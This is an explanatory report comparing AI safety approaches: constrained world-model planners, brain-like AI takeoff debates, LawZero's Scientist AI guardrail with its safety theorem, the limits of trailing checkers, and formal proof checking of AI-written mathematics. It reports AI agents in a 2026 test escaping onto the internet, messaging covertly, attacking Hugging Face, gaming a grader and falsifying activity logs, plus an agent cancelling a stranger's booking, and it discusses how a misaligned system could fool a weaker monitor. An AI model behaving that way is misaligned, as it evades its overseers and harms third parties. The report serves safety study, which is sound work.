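LeCun also says his kind of AI will be "safer and, in a way, more controllable", as quoted by the Singapore Economic Development Board. His reason concerns how the system would choose its actions.

A language model produces its answer a piece at a time, and its developers make it behave by training it on examples and ratings. What it learned about safety is mixed up with everything else it learned, and an unusual request may get around it. LeCun's design separates the parts. A world model predicts what each action would lead to, a cost function scores the predicted states, and a planner searches for the actions with the best score. If s is the current representation of the world and a is an action, the planner looks for the sequence of actions that minimises

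C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T)

where each state follows from the one before, s_{t+1} = P(s_t, a_t), and every state satisfies a constraint, G(s_t) ≤ 0. The cost C measures how far the system is from finishing the task, and G encodes a rule such as "stay at least 50 cm away from people". The system carries out the first action, looks at the result and plans again.

Part of this already works. Meta released V-JEPA 2 in 2025, while LeCun was still there. The model was trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. Given a picture of the desired result, it could plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. These experiments tested competence and did not show whether constraints of this kind would keep anyone safe.

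The design has two advantages. A constraint applies to every plan the system considers, whatever a user types, and an operator can tighten it without retraining the world model. But the system's safety still depends on C and G being right, and they can be wrong in several ways.

The most familiar problem is that the stated objective isn't what people wanted. The boat-racing programs that circled endlessly for points had an explicit objective and pursued it well. A more capable planner would pursue a mistaken objective more effectively. A system trained on video might also lack the human values that language models absorb from text.

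Constraints also have to refer to things the system represents. "Stay 50 cm away from people" is fairly easy to translate into numbers, but "don't do anything the owner would object to" is not. Somebody would probably have to train another neural network to recognise violations, and that network will miss some. The planner then searches through many plans for one that scores well and that the network doesn't flag. This is uncomfortably similar to how the adversary found KataGo's weakness, and a planner can do the same without bad intentions.

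The world model's predictions can also be wrong. If its distances can be off by 20 cm, a robot that plans to pass someone at 50 cm may pass at 30 cm. An efficient planner will often choose plans right at the minimum allowed distance, since keeping farther away usually takes longer, so these errors will matter more often than one might expect. And because a JEPA leaves out details that are hard to predict, it could leave out some that matter a great deal, like a child who might run out from behind a parked car.

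None of this makes the design worse than a language model, whose rules are even harder to determine. But the claim that it is safer depends on how its parts fit together, and nobody has shown that they make a system safer when it is capable enough to be dangerous. Byrnes goes further, complaining that almost everyone trying to invent a more powerful paradigm describes the work in safety-sounding terms such as "controllability" and "robustness". He thinks most of them are sincere but mistaken.

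### When the trailing paradigm is the danger

In two 2025 essays, Byrnes argued that the greatest danger comes from a paradigm that barely works yet. He doesn't expect language models ever to reach superintelligence, which he defines as AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He expects a different, brain-like kind of AI to reach it with very little warning, probably in 5 to 25 years.

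His argument starts from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain. It has a fairly uniform structure, and he thinks it runs a general learning algorithm. People with essentially the same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, but its existence means there is at least one very powerful way of learning that AI researchers have not found.

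Such an algorithm could look useless until shortly before it became dangerous. Language models were useful early because they imitate what people have written. A brain-like system would have to work out everything for itself, much as AlphaZero had to discover Go strategy from the rules alone. It would therefore attract little attention or money until it could do things that language models can't. By then, Byrnes thinks, researchers would already have had the difficult insights. He guesses that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take zero to 30 person-years of research, spread over at most about two years.

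He also estimates that training it would take less than a thousandth of the computation that training GPT-4 took in 2022. At the prices that one commenter gave in 2025, that comes to about $13,000. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then afford to train a superintelligence, and rules aimed at giant data centres would barely affect them.

If Byrnes is right, the sceptic is wrong to focus on how far a paradigm trails the frontier. A weak system can't do much damage today, but that gap is a poor guide to how dangerous the paradigm will be in two years. On his view, donors who fund brain-like AI as an alternative to language models would bring the danger closer, and he says that inventing the next paradigm is part of the problem. He would rather people worked out now how to give such a system safe motivations and how to test it in isolation, because there may be no time later.

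His estimates drew a lot of criticism. The most detailed came from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, who expects that weaker versions of any new paradigm will come first. Developers could combine these with language models or train them partly on human examples, which would make progress more gradual. He also expects the paradigm to need enormous clusters of chips at first and much less hardware later. In that case, somebody would use it to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

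Go provides evidence for both. In a single training run, AlphaGo Zero (AlphaZero's predecessor) went from roughly the level of the world's thousandth-best player to better than anyone in about 25 hours. But Go programs as a whole took many years to pass through the range of human ability. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more computation.

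How reassuring that is depends on the paradigm's starting cost. If the first system at a skilled human level costs $100 million to train, using 300 times as much computation would cost $30 billion, and the world would probably have some years to respond. If it costs $13,000, the same increase would cost about $4 million, roughly what Anthropic now spends on computing in an hour. Most of the disagreement about warning time is therefore about how much computation the new algorithm would need when it first works, which nobody can measure before the algorithm exists.

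Other critics questioned the argument from the brain. One pointed out that evolution works by small improvements, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were each useful on their own, and researchers should see benefits as they discover each one. A commenter replied that a copy of a modern steam engine, built piece by piece, may not move until the last piece is in place, even though engineers developed the engine in small steps. Another critic doubted that there is a missing algorithm. Several quite different architectures have matched the transformer without clearly beating it, which might mean that they all run into the same limit, or that they have too much in common to show what a really different method could do.

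One part of Byrnes's case looks weaker now than it did in 2025. He expected language models to remain research tools, like code editors, and not to become researchers themselves. Since then, a language model has produced a proof for a Millennium Prize problem. If there is a simpler and more powerful way to learn, language models may well help to find it, most likely in a leading laboratory with tens of thousands of chips. That makes a surprise from an unknown group less likely. It could also make the new paradigm arrive much sooner, and Byrnes might fairly answer that a sudden jump inside OpenAI would be no easier to handle.

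The history of neural networks supports Byrnes in that nearly all experts overlooked the trailing paradigm, which then took over their field within two years. It supports Greenblatt in that neural networks needed another decade and a vast increase in computing to become powerful enough to frighten many people. On balance, Byrnes's most extreme numbers seem unlikely, but they still justify some preparation. A few dozen researchers studying how to make brain-like AI safe would cost about as much as CIFAR's programme did, and their work would keep most of its value even if there turned out to be five years of warning.

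### Why near-parity may not be enough

Even if an alternative almost catches up and really is safer, people still have to switch to it, and what happened in computer vision around 2012 is discouraging. The field's leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues because it used neural networks and so, the reviewers thought, gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The reviewers wanted methods that people could understand, which many people also want from AI today. The field gave up that preference almost immediately once neural networks, though opaque, made about 40% fewer errors.

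To switch to an alternative slightly worse than the frontier, users would have to accept a safety tax, meaning a loss of capability in exchange for safety. A software company whose coding system succeeds on 85% of tasks won't readily accept one that succeeds on 80%, particularly if its rivals keep the better one. Armies would probably be even less willing to switch.

Lower prices could change this. If a model 660 times smaller could do the same work, many customers would switch without thinking about safety. Trust could also change it in some fields, given how long courts and hospitals have kept using simple statistical methods. A law could make people use the safer system even if it were much worse, as in Dalrymple's proposed agreement, where 5% of the value was enough.

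Such a law would be easier to enforce against today's frontier models than against the kind of system Byrnes expects. Training a leading language model takes a huge data centre, which is difficult to hide. If a dangerous system needed only a few graphics cards, a ban would mostly stop people who obey the law. Legal replacement is therefore most practical while the dangerous paradigm is expensive to train.

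The benefit of partial switching depends on why the frontier systems would fail. Suppose five developers run frontier systems, and each has an independent 0.4% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total of about 2%. If four of them switch to an alternative with a tenth of the risk, the total falls to about 0.56%. Suppose instead that there is a 2% chance that the design they all share is misaligned, in which case any one developer using it is enough to cause a catastrophe. If four developers switch, the fifth still keeps the entire 2% risk in place, and the alternative adds its own 0.2%.

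The truth probably lies between the two calculations. Systems of the same kind share many of their faults, which favours the second calculation, but having fewer systems in fewer places also means fewer occasions for something to go wrong. The remaining developer might also be the most reckless of the five, or might gain enough customers from the others' restraint to move faster. A safer system in wide use does nothing about either risk unless it also helps people detect or resist the dangerous one.

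If the replacement succeeds completely, it becomes the new frontier, and people will depend on it as heavily as they did on the old one. This happened with neural networks, which CIFAR backed when they were an unpopular alternative and nobody worried that they might be dangerous. Hinton, who ran the programme for ten years, now spends much of his time arguing for more research on how to keep AI under human control, and Bengio runs an organisation that is trying to build a safer kind of AI. If AMI's world models replaced language models in the 2030s, they would need a hedge too. The obvious candidate would be language models, which would by then be the trailing paradigm, because people would have studied their faults for more than a decade.

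## Checking the frontier: LawZero's Scientist AI

A system that checks a frontier AI's actions can in principle be useful while it is still much less capable than that AI. It stops only the actions that look too dangerous, so users can keep the frontier system, whereas a replacement would have to persuade them to switch. LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, is making probably the most ambitious attempt to build a checker from a different kind of AI. Its system, Scientist AI, is meant to explain the world and make honest predictions about it without having any goals of its own.

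LawZero began with 15 employees and $30 million from donors, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing power. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, according to LawZero. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will pay for researchers, a Berlin office and dedicated computing in Canada. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* explains that Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail that estimates whether an action by a model such as Claude or Gemini could cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high.

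C$300 million is about $210 million, or two days of Anthropic's computing bill. If LawZero spent all of it on computing over three years, the lag formula would put Scientist AI roughly three to four and a half years behind the frontier. LawZero will therefore almost certainly be checking systems more capable than its own.

LawZero has two plans for doing so, both set out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). In the short term, developers can adapt existing language models to estimate risks and give short explanations. In the long term, LawZero wants to train Scientist AI from scratch, because a model that first learned to imitate people may have picked up human drives. The short-term version would be much closer to the frontier but, like ARIA's gatekeeper, could inherit the faults of existing models. Only the long-term version is really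 a separate paradigm.

### Recording claims as claims

Language models learn from text that includes lies, sales talk and pleas for mercy. Bengio suspects that imitating this text, along with later training that rewards answers people like, gives models goals nobody intended. Scientist AI would learn from much the same text, but in a different form.

First, software turns each piece of text into a record of who said what, and when. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The software records that the company said so on a particular date, which is true whether or not the product is safe. Text that is neither true nor false is handled the same way, so "Hello!" becomes the fact that a particular person said "Hello!" Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements are recorded as plain facts. *Safety from Honesty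 in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) specifies what this software must achieve but not how to write it.

Most of what people want to know appears in such data only as claims, so the system also has to learn to judge claims that nobody has verified. When a record shows that someone claimed x, a component called the Explainer must propose "x is true" as one possible reason, alongside others such as a wish to sell something. A neural network, the Predictor, then estimates how likely each reason is, and training favours estimates that explain the records as a whole. For example, if a drug works, that single fact can explain trial results, doctors' reports and articles in several languages, which would otherwise each need their own explanation.

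A user can then ask separately whether people would say that the product is safe and whether it is safe. A language model has no clear division between these questions, which is one reason its answers may be what people want to hear.

### Training towards the Bayesian posterior

The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that a statement is true given the available evidence and some starting assumptions. For a statement y in a context x, it is

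P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

where D_n is the set of n records and P_0 is the prior, meaning the probabilities assigned before seeing any records.

Suppose the Predictor's other evidence gives a product a 70% chance of being safe, and that companies call their products safe 95% of the time when they are and 80% of the time when they aren't. After the company calls this one safe, the probability is

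(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.73

The company's announcement hardly matters, because it would probably have made the same announcement even if the product were unsafe. If an independent laboratory that approves 95% of safe products and only 5% of unsafe ones also calls the product safe, the probability that it is safe rises to 98%.

The prior favours simple explanations. Each extra bit needed to describe an explanation halves its prior probability, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that this counts against explanations with a hidden agenda, since the agenda takes extra bits to describe and doesn't improve the fit with the evidence.

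No computer can calculate the exact posterior over every possible explanation of everything people have written. The Predictor approximates it, either by answering immediately or by averaging over several sets of reasons that the Explainer proposes. More computing power should make the approximation more accurate. Bengio presents this as an advantage over current systems, which seem to become more prone to deception as they grow. A shortage of computing power is therefore a safety problem for LawZero as well as a competitive one.

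### Training without a stake in the outcome

Bengio calls the training "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers may not reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of the effects of its answers. They train it on a fixed set of records and may not choose between saved versions by comparing their results in use. Events after release can enter the next training set, but only as ordinary records. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for a plan to develop over many answers.

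If depositors read a forecast that their bank will fail and withdraw their money, the forecast comes true. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts could learn to make self-fulfilling ones. The Predictor is not rewarded for this. It can still predict the effects of publishing a forecast. If several different forecasts would each come true once published, separate software chooses between them using written rules that people can audit.

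Bengio and colleagues express this mathematically as a symmetry. If two futures are equally likely under the prior, swapping them should not change how training proceeds. In their example, a number moves up or down at random, and the Predictor's published forecasts influence which way it goes. A Predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the number to +10 from both sides, because it would have to pull just as hard towards −10. The symmetry therefore rules out many hidden goals, but the Predictor could still steer the number towards zero, which stays the same when up and down are swapped.

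Scientist AI differs from a language model mainly in its objective and in how its data are labelled. It can use the same kind of network and the same underlying text. The evidence about shared errors suggests that changing the objective is more promising than changing the architecture alone. But Scientist AI and a language model may both overlook a danger that no one has written about.

### The guardrail

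In Lu and Bengio's example, an AI agent is about to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, to interrupt an essential service and to introduce another weakness. Ordinary software then compares these estimates with limits that people have set. It can let the agent go ahead, require more checks, ask a person or stop the action.

The 2025 version of the guardrail also handles vague rules, such as "don't harm users", that have several reasonable readings. It estimates the chance that an action would violate at least one of those readings and rejects the action if the chance is above a threshold.

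The 2026 version compares acting with not acting. Bengio and colleagues work it out for the Predictor's own answers, since publishing an answer is also an action. If H is the harm that the designers want to avoid and Q is the Predictor's estimate, the increase in risk is

Δ = logit Q(H | release the answer) − logit Q(H | withhold it)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The guardrail withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold α.

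On this scale, with α = 1, the guardrail would block an answer that raised the risk from 0.1% to 0.3%, because the odds triple, but would allow one that raised it from 10% to 20%. An operator would probably want an absolute limit too, as in the 2025 version.

A series of small risks can also slip through. Suppose α is 0.01, and an agent takes 1,000 actions that each stay just below it. If the increases add up, they multiply the odds of harm by about 22,000, which turns a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2%. Bengio and colleagues recognise that limiting each step does not by itself limit the total risk, and suggest a risk budget for the whole series as one remedy.

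### The 2026 safety bound

A guardrail is not much use if the system behind it is misaligned. A Predictor with a hidden goal could understate the risk of the actions that serve that goal. The 2026 paper's main theorem puts an upper bound on the chance that training produces such a system.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering at all. Their bound is

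P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To define the two terms, the paper sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their distance from the training target.

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are still random.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of a band.

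If at most one in a billion Predictors in each band is dangerous before training, and training can multiply that share by at most 1,000, then the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. This follows because the dangerous share of each band after training is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

The hard part is showing that the two numbers are small. For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, the Predictor might have to approve 100 bad replies to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 1 in 10^20,000.

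The paper offers this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Independence would be a poor assumption here, because a Predictor that fails to detect the harm in flattery might approve all 10,000 replies, just as a single mistake about circles made many of the coding agents' programs fail together. The paper's appendix acknowledges a version of this problem, noting that the rarity argument can fail if dangerous errors lie in directions that training barely penalises.

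The argument that C_bad is small relies on consequence-invariant training. If no training signal depends on what the Predictor's answers cause, training doesn't directly favour dangerous answers. It could still favour them by accident if they share some feature that makes a network easier to train.

The full safety argument needs several assumptions:

- Dangerous Predictors are rare in every band, because the harm in question takes many coordinated errors.
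- Training multiplies their share by no more than C_bad, and cannot produce any Predictor that had no chance of arising at the start.
- No part of training rewards the effects of the Predictor's answers.
- The exact posterior is the only perfect solution to the training task, and training gives enough weight to questions about harm.
- Nobody has chosen the data or the prior so as to steer the system towards harm.
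- The exact posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail, over a whole series of answers and not just one at a time.
- Withholding an answer is the safe option.

Nobody can currently calculate C_bad or R_shell for a real system. Researchers could search for dangerous Predictors among those with similar training error, and finding many would show that R_shell is not small. But the space of Predictors is so large that a search that found none would prove little. So the theorem is more useful as a list of what LawZero would have to establish than as a reason for confidence now.

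### Honest mistakes

The bound does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes that a Predictor makes because it has too little data or computing power. This is the kind of error a trailing checker is most likely to make.

Suppose a frontier agent proposes a change to a hospital's network that opens a security hole of a kind nobody has described before. A less capable Predictor evaluates the change, estimates the risk at 0.01% and approves it. Attackers then get in through the hole, even though the Predictor had no hidden goal and its estimate was honest.

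Even a perfect Predictor could make this mistake. The theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, not by what actually happens. If the records contain no sign of a hazard, the posterior will not reflect it, and a Predictor that approves the action still counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems do not settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

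They also leave out people who misuse the system, the safety of agents built on it, and questions designed to fool it. Such questions are a particular worry for a checker, since a misaligned frontier system might learn to write them.

These limits are reasonable for a paper about misalignment, because no theorem about training can guarantee that a system knows enough. But a hedge needs a checker that is competent as well as honest, since an honest checker can report only the dangers it recognises. LawZero's limited budget makes competence harder to secure than honesty.

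### How much risk a checker removes

If the frontier system's failures do harm only when the checker lets them through, the remaining risk is

risk = P(the frontier system fails) × P(the checker misses the failure, given that it happens)

If a frontier system has a 2% chance of failing badly, a checker that misses 10% of such failures leaves a risk of 0.2%. If the checker misses 60% of them because the frontier system is more capable than it in exactly those cases, the risk is 1.2%.

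The same checker could produce both results. Testers can try it only on failures they know how to stage, and it might miss 10% of those. But the failures that matter most may be ones only a more capable system would come up with. An operator who used the test's 10% in the formula would then underestimate the risk by a factor of six.

A low miss rate isn't enough either, because a checker that blocked every action would miss nothing. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the checker catches 90% of harmful actions but also stops 1% of harmless ones. It will raise about 110 false alarms for every harmful action it catches. People who have to investigate every alarm will be tempted to raise the threshold for blocking an action, which would let more harmful actions through.

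A checker can also change how often the frontier system fails. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent handling an appeal to restore a video. The agent asked a guardrail about its plan, took the resulting risk score of zero as evidence that all the procedural conditions had been met, and went ahead with the plan unchanged. If such false reassurance raised the chance of a bad failure from 2% to 3.3%, a checker that missed 60% of failures would not reduce the risk. One that missed only 10% would still reduce it unless the failure rate rose to 20%.

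That guardrail gave its verdict to the agent as advice. It would be safer to send the verdict to separate software that controls whether the action happens. Lu and Bengio also propose silent monitoring, in which a separate monitor receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel that the agent cannot use to learn how the monitor works.

### How far behind a checker can be

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that weaker AI systems' success at overseeing stronger ones generally fell steeply as the gap in ability grew. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) goes further, arguing that if a guardrail has to be as intelligent as the system it oversees, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted system at all. This objection applies the sceptic's earlier demand for capability parity to the checker.

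One reply is that judging an action may be easier than coming up with it. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian man who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so it removed the person at the front of the queue. When the man objected, it could not undo the cancellation. Finding that flaw took some skill, but a much weaker system could have recognised that the agent was about to cancel a stranger's booking.

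A checker can flag many harmful actions without understanding the plan behind them. Deleting backups, sending money to an unknown account and copying a model to an outside server are suspicious whoever does them. A weakness hidden in a long software patch is harder to catch, because each line may look normal and the checker has to understand the program about as well as its author did. Developers can avoid part of this problem where a small program can check a proof exactly, but nobody can prove that a business plan or a piece of medical advice is harmless.

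An operator can also make checking easier by requiring an agent to explain its actions and work in small steps. Scientist AI seems well suited to this, because it could record each explanation as the agent's claim and then estimate whether it was true. It might learn from frontier models' answers in the same way, without treating them as facts, which could make up for some of LawZero's lack of money. But a capable agent may also be good at inventing explanations that a weaker system would rate as true.

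Another reply is that a checker can abstain when it cannot judge an action reliably. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests a guardrail that produces a range of risk estimates and compares the highest with its limit. If the limit is 1% and the estimates run from 0.1% to 5%, the guardrail does not approve the action, and can leave the decision to someone else. If the outclassed checker above abstained in two thirds of the cases it would otherwise have missed, and the operator stopped all of those actions, the miss rate would fall from 60% to 20% and the risk from 1.2% to 0.4%.

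But the further behind the checker is, the more often it will be unsure and abstain, so more of the frontier system's useful work has to wait for a person or never happens. An operator may accept these delays and lost work for a few dangerous actions, such as changing the controls of a power station, but not for every email. Abstaining is also safe only if doing nothing is safe, and an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system can't simply stop.

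A more serious difficulty is that a checker has to detect when its own judgments are unreliable. Bengio and colleagues prove that confident errors become rare as training continues, provided that the Predictor converges on the posterior for the kinds of questions it receives in use. But a trailing checker has had less training than its developers would like, and the frontier system affects which questions it receives. KataGo would not have abstained in the games it lost, because the adversary had learned to lead it into positions that it confidently misjudged.

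How far a checker can trail the frontier therefore depends on what the frontier system is doing. If the system makes careless or crude mistakes, a checker several years behind could catch many of them, especially when the harm is obvious from the action itself. If the system is misaligned and understands how the checker works, it can look for harmful actions that the checker will approve, and a checker that far behind will probably miss most of them. Scientist AI's honesty would still help in the second case, because a checker built from another frontier model might also be misaligned and approve harmful actions deliberately. But an honest checker can still approve a harmful action because it doesn't understand it.

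### Where people install the checker

A checker protects only where people install it. Suppose the 2% risk is spread evenly over all uses of frontier AI, the checker misses 10% of failures, and people install it for 90% of uses. The remaining risk is 0.38%, and more than half of it comes from the uses without a checker. Even a perfect checker would leave a 0.2% risk. If a single unchecked copy of a misaligned model could cause the whole catastrophe, the checker might hardly reduce the risk.

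The most dangerous uses of AI may also be the ones without a checker. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that agents taking a cybersecurity test had escaped onto the public internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Lu and Bengio, later investigations found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a service meant only for installing software, and that roughly 700 took part in the attack. They were trying to learn how the test's grader worked so that they could make answers reached by a shortcut look legitimate. This happened during a developer's own testing, where a guardrail sold to hospitals and banks would have made no difference.

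A guardrail inside the test might not have been enough either. Some of the agents had worked out how to make the activity log show a different command from the one they had run, so a checker that relied on the log would have been judging actions that never took place. People also have to respond to warnings. An OpenAI team noticed some of the unauthorised messages in late May but did not recognise what they meant, and the wider investigation did not begin until 19 July.

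Companies have more reason to install a checker than to switch to a weaker replacement, because a checker lets them keep most of the frontier system's abilities and avoid some expensive accidents. They have less reason to use it on internal research, where it slows their staff and outsiders can't see whether it is there. Canada and Germany could require a checker on the AI systems their agencies buy. They have much less influence over what an American or Chinese laboratory runs internally, and a working Scientist AI would make no difference there unless the laboratories agreed to use it or their own governments made them.

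## Proof checkers and AI-written mathematics

Scientist AI may fail as a checker when it cannot judge what a frontier system proposes. In mathematics, people can avoid this problem by having the frontier system write its work in a form that a very simple program can check. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The program that checked the proofs follows fixed rules, has no training and could not have found any of them.

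### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematics in a formal language precise enough for a computer to check every step of a proof. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), more than 700 people have contributed to Lean's library, mathlib, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite.

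The part of Lean that decides whether a proof is valid is a small program called the kernel. A user can find a proof in any way, including by asking a language model, but the finished proof has to pass the kernel. A very short example looks like this:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Everything before the sign := is the statement. It means that for any two claims p and q, if h is a proof of "p and q", then "q and p" is also true. The proof comes after the sign, and the kernel checks it roughly as follows:

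1. Since h proves "p and q", its first part, h.1, proves p and its second part, h.2, proves q.
2. The angle brackets combine two proofs into a proof of an "and" statement, in the order given.
3. So h.2 followed by h.1 proves "q and p".
4. This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof.

If the author had written ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, it would prove "p and q", and the kernel would reject it. The kernel would do the same whether the author was a student or a frontier model, however persuasive the explanation. Checking proofs also doesn't change the kernel, so an AI system can't gradually train it to be more lenient.

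### Why checking is easier than finding

Suppose a proof has 50 steps, with ten plausible moves at each. There are then 10^50 possible sequences, and a computer that tried a trillion per second would need about 3 × 10^30 years to try them all. Checking a finished proof takes only 50 steps. Real provers are good at guessing which moves are promising, so they don't have to try everything. The kernel lacks this ability but doesn't need it, because it only checks finished proofs.

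Checking can still take a lot of computing power. In September 2026 Anthropic published a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard tried to check it on his own machine but quickly ran out of memory, as he recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough to check the proof without a more intelligent kernel.

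The kernel can be this simple because the prover does all the extra work. Until recently, that work took too much effort for most purposes. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took roughly 20 person-years and 500,000 lines. Anthropic's agents wrote 26 times as many lines in 11 days. So the kernel became more useful as frontier AI improved, whereas a learned checker's job usually gets harder as the system it checks improves.

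### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 AI agents found a flow that does. They took 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. GPT-6 Astra, a significantly weaker model than the one that found the proof, then translated the proof into Lean and verified it in another 17 hours.

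The kernel determined whether the formal theorem had a valid proof, but people still had to decide whether it was the right theorem. The official problem has four versions, A to D, and C and D say that a flow can break down. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the collection of Lean files for the result, lists C and D as the theorems proved. Both allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Someone who had only heard that the equations "blow up" might assume there was no outside force, but that would be a different theorem.

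The proof also has a written version, which the kernel did not check. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof does not correspond to it. The paper also proves that translating ambiguous mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a good reason not to treat the Lean proof as a check on the written one. It doesn't undermine the theorem, because a valid Lean proof of the right statement is enough, even if it differs from the written proof. The general result concerns arbitrary text, and a mathematician can often settle what one short statement means by reading it carefully.

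Some mathematicians already delay announcing results until a proof checker has verified them. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, released three results that Lean had verified just before OpenAI's announcement. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), they held back a fourth because the verification had not finished.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

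The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which two computer scientists proposed in 1999, is about the gap between finding a solution and checking one. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n on-off switches and a long list of conditions, each involving three switches. The task is to find out whether some setting of the switches meets every condition. Anyone can check a proposed setting by going through the list once, but trying every setting takes up to 2^n attempts, or about 10^30 for 100 switches. Under the hypothesis, the number of steps grows exponentially even with the best method, and the worst cases take at least about 2^(δn) steps for some fixed number δ above zero.

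In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) dates the discovery of its core algorithm to 16 October and describes it as the work of a model with no human input. In both companies' papers, the number of steps is at most

2^(c × n × log log n / √(log n))

for some constant c. As n grows, log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below δn however small δ is. That makes the hypothesis false.

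The kernel accepted both companies' Lean proofs, but neither proof quite matched its paper. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI's Lean theorem has (log log n)² in place of log log n. This bound is slightly weaker but still refutes the hypothesis, because the exponent still shrinks relative to n. Szeider read the formal statement and reported in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound. Both Lean proofs also counted steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers described an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, noticed this on the day of the announcement and, eleven days later, reported checks that closed the gap.

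Anthropic used copies of the model that wrote the Lean proof to compare that proof with the printed one. This is a weak check, since copies of a model are likely to overlook the same things. Lean's kernel doesn't share the model's blind spots, but it only checks whether the Lean proof is valid, not whether it matches the printed one.

In practice, finding a solution is still much harder than checking one. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds no gain from algorithms of Anthropic's type below about 2^6000 variables. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that 3-SAT still takes nearly exponential time under a weaker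 hypothesis, which remains plausible. But nobody has proved that finding solutions has to be hard. If someone discovered a fast, practical method for puzzles like 3-SAT, it could also find formal proofs of any reasonable length, and a prover would need much less skill.

### Yang–Mills

Physicists use quantum Yang–Mills theory to describe the strong nuclear force, but for decades nobody could show that it was mathematically well defined. OpenAI's AI proved that it is, and the company gave the material to a committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross.

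The committee spent much of its effort on the definitions. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for a problem like this, a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and the hard question is whether the theorem is the one announced. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was a bit too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

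Gross and the other four also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, a problem no kernel could have detected. So even in mathematics, the field best suited to formal checking, a very simple program did most of the checking, but the rest took five eminent specialists, and few people could have replaced them.

### Software with proofs

A program is a precise object, so people can also prove theorems about what it does. They write a specification, which is a formal statement of how the program should behave, and then prove that the program meets it.

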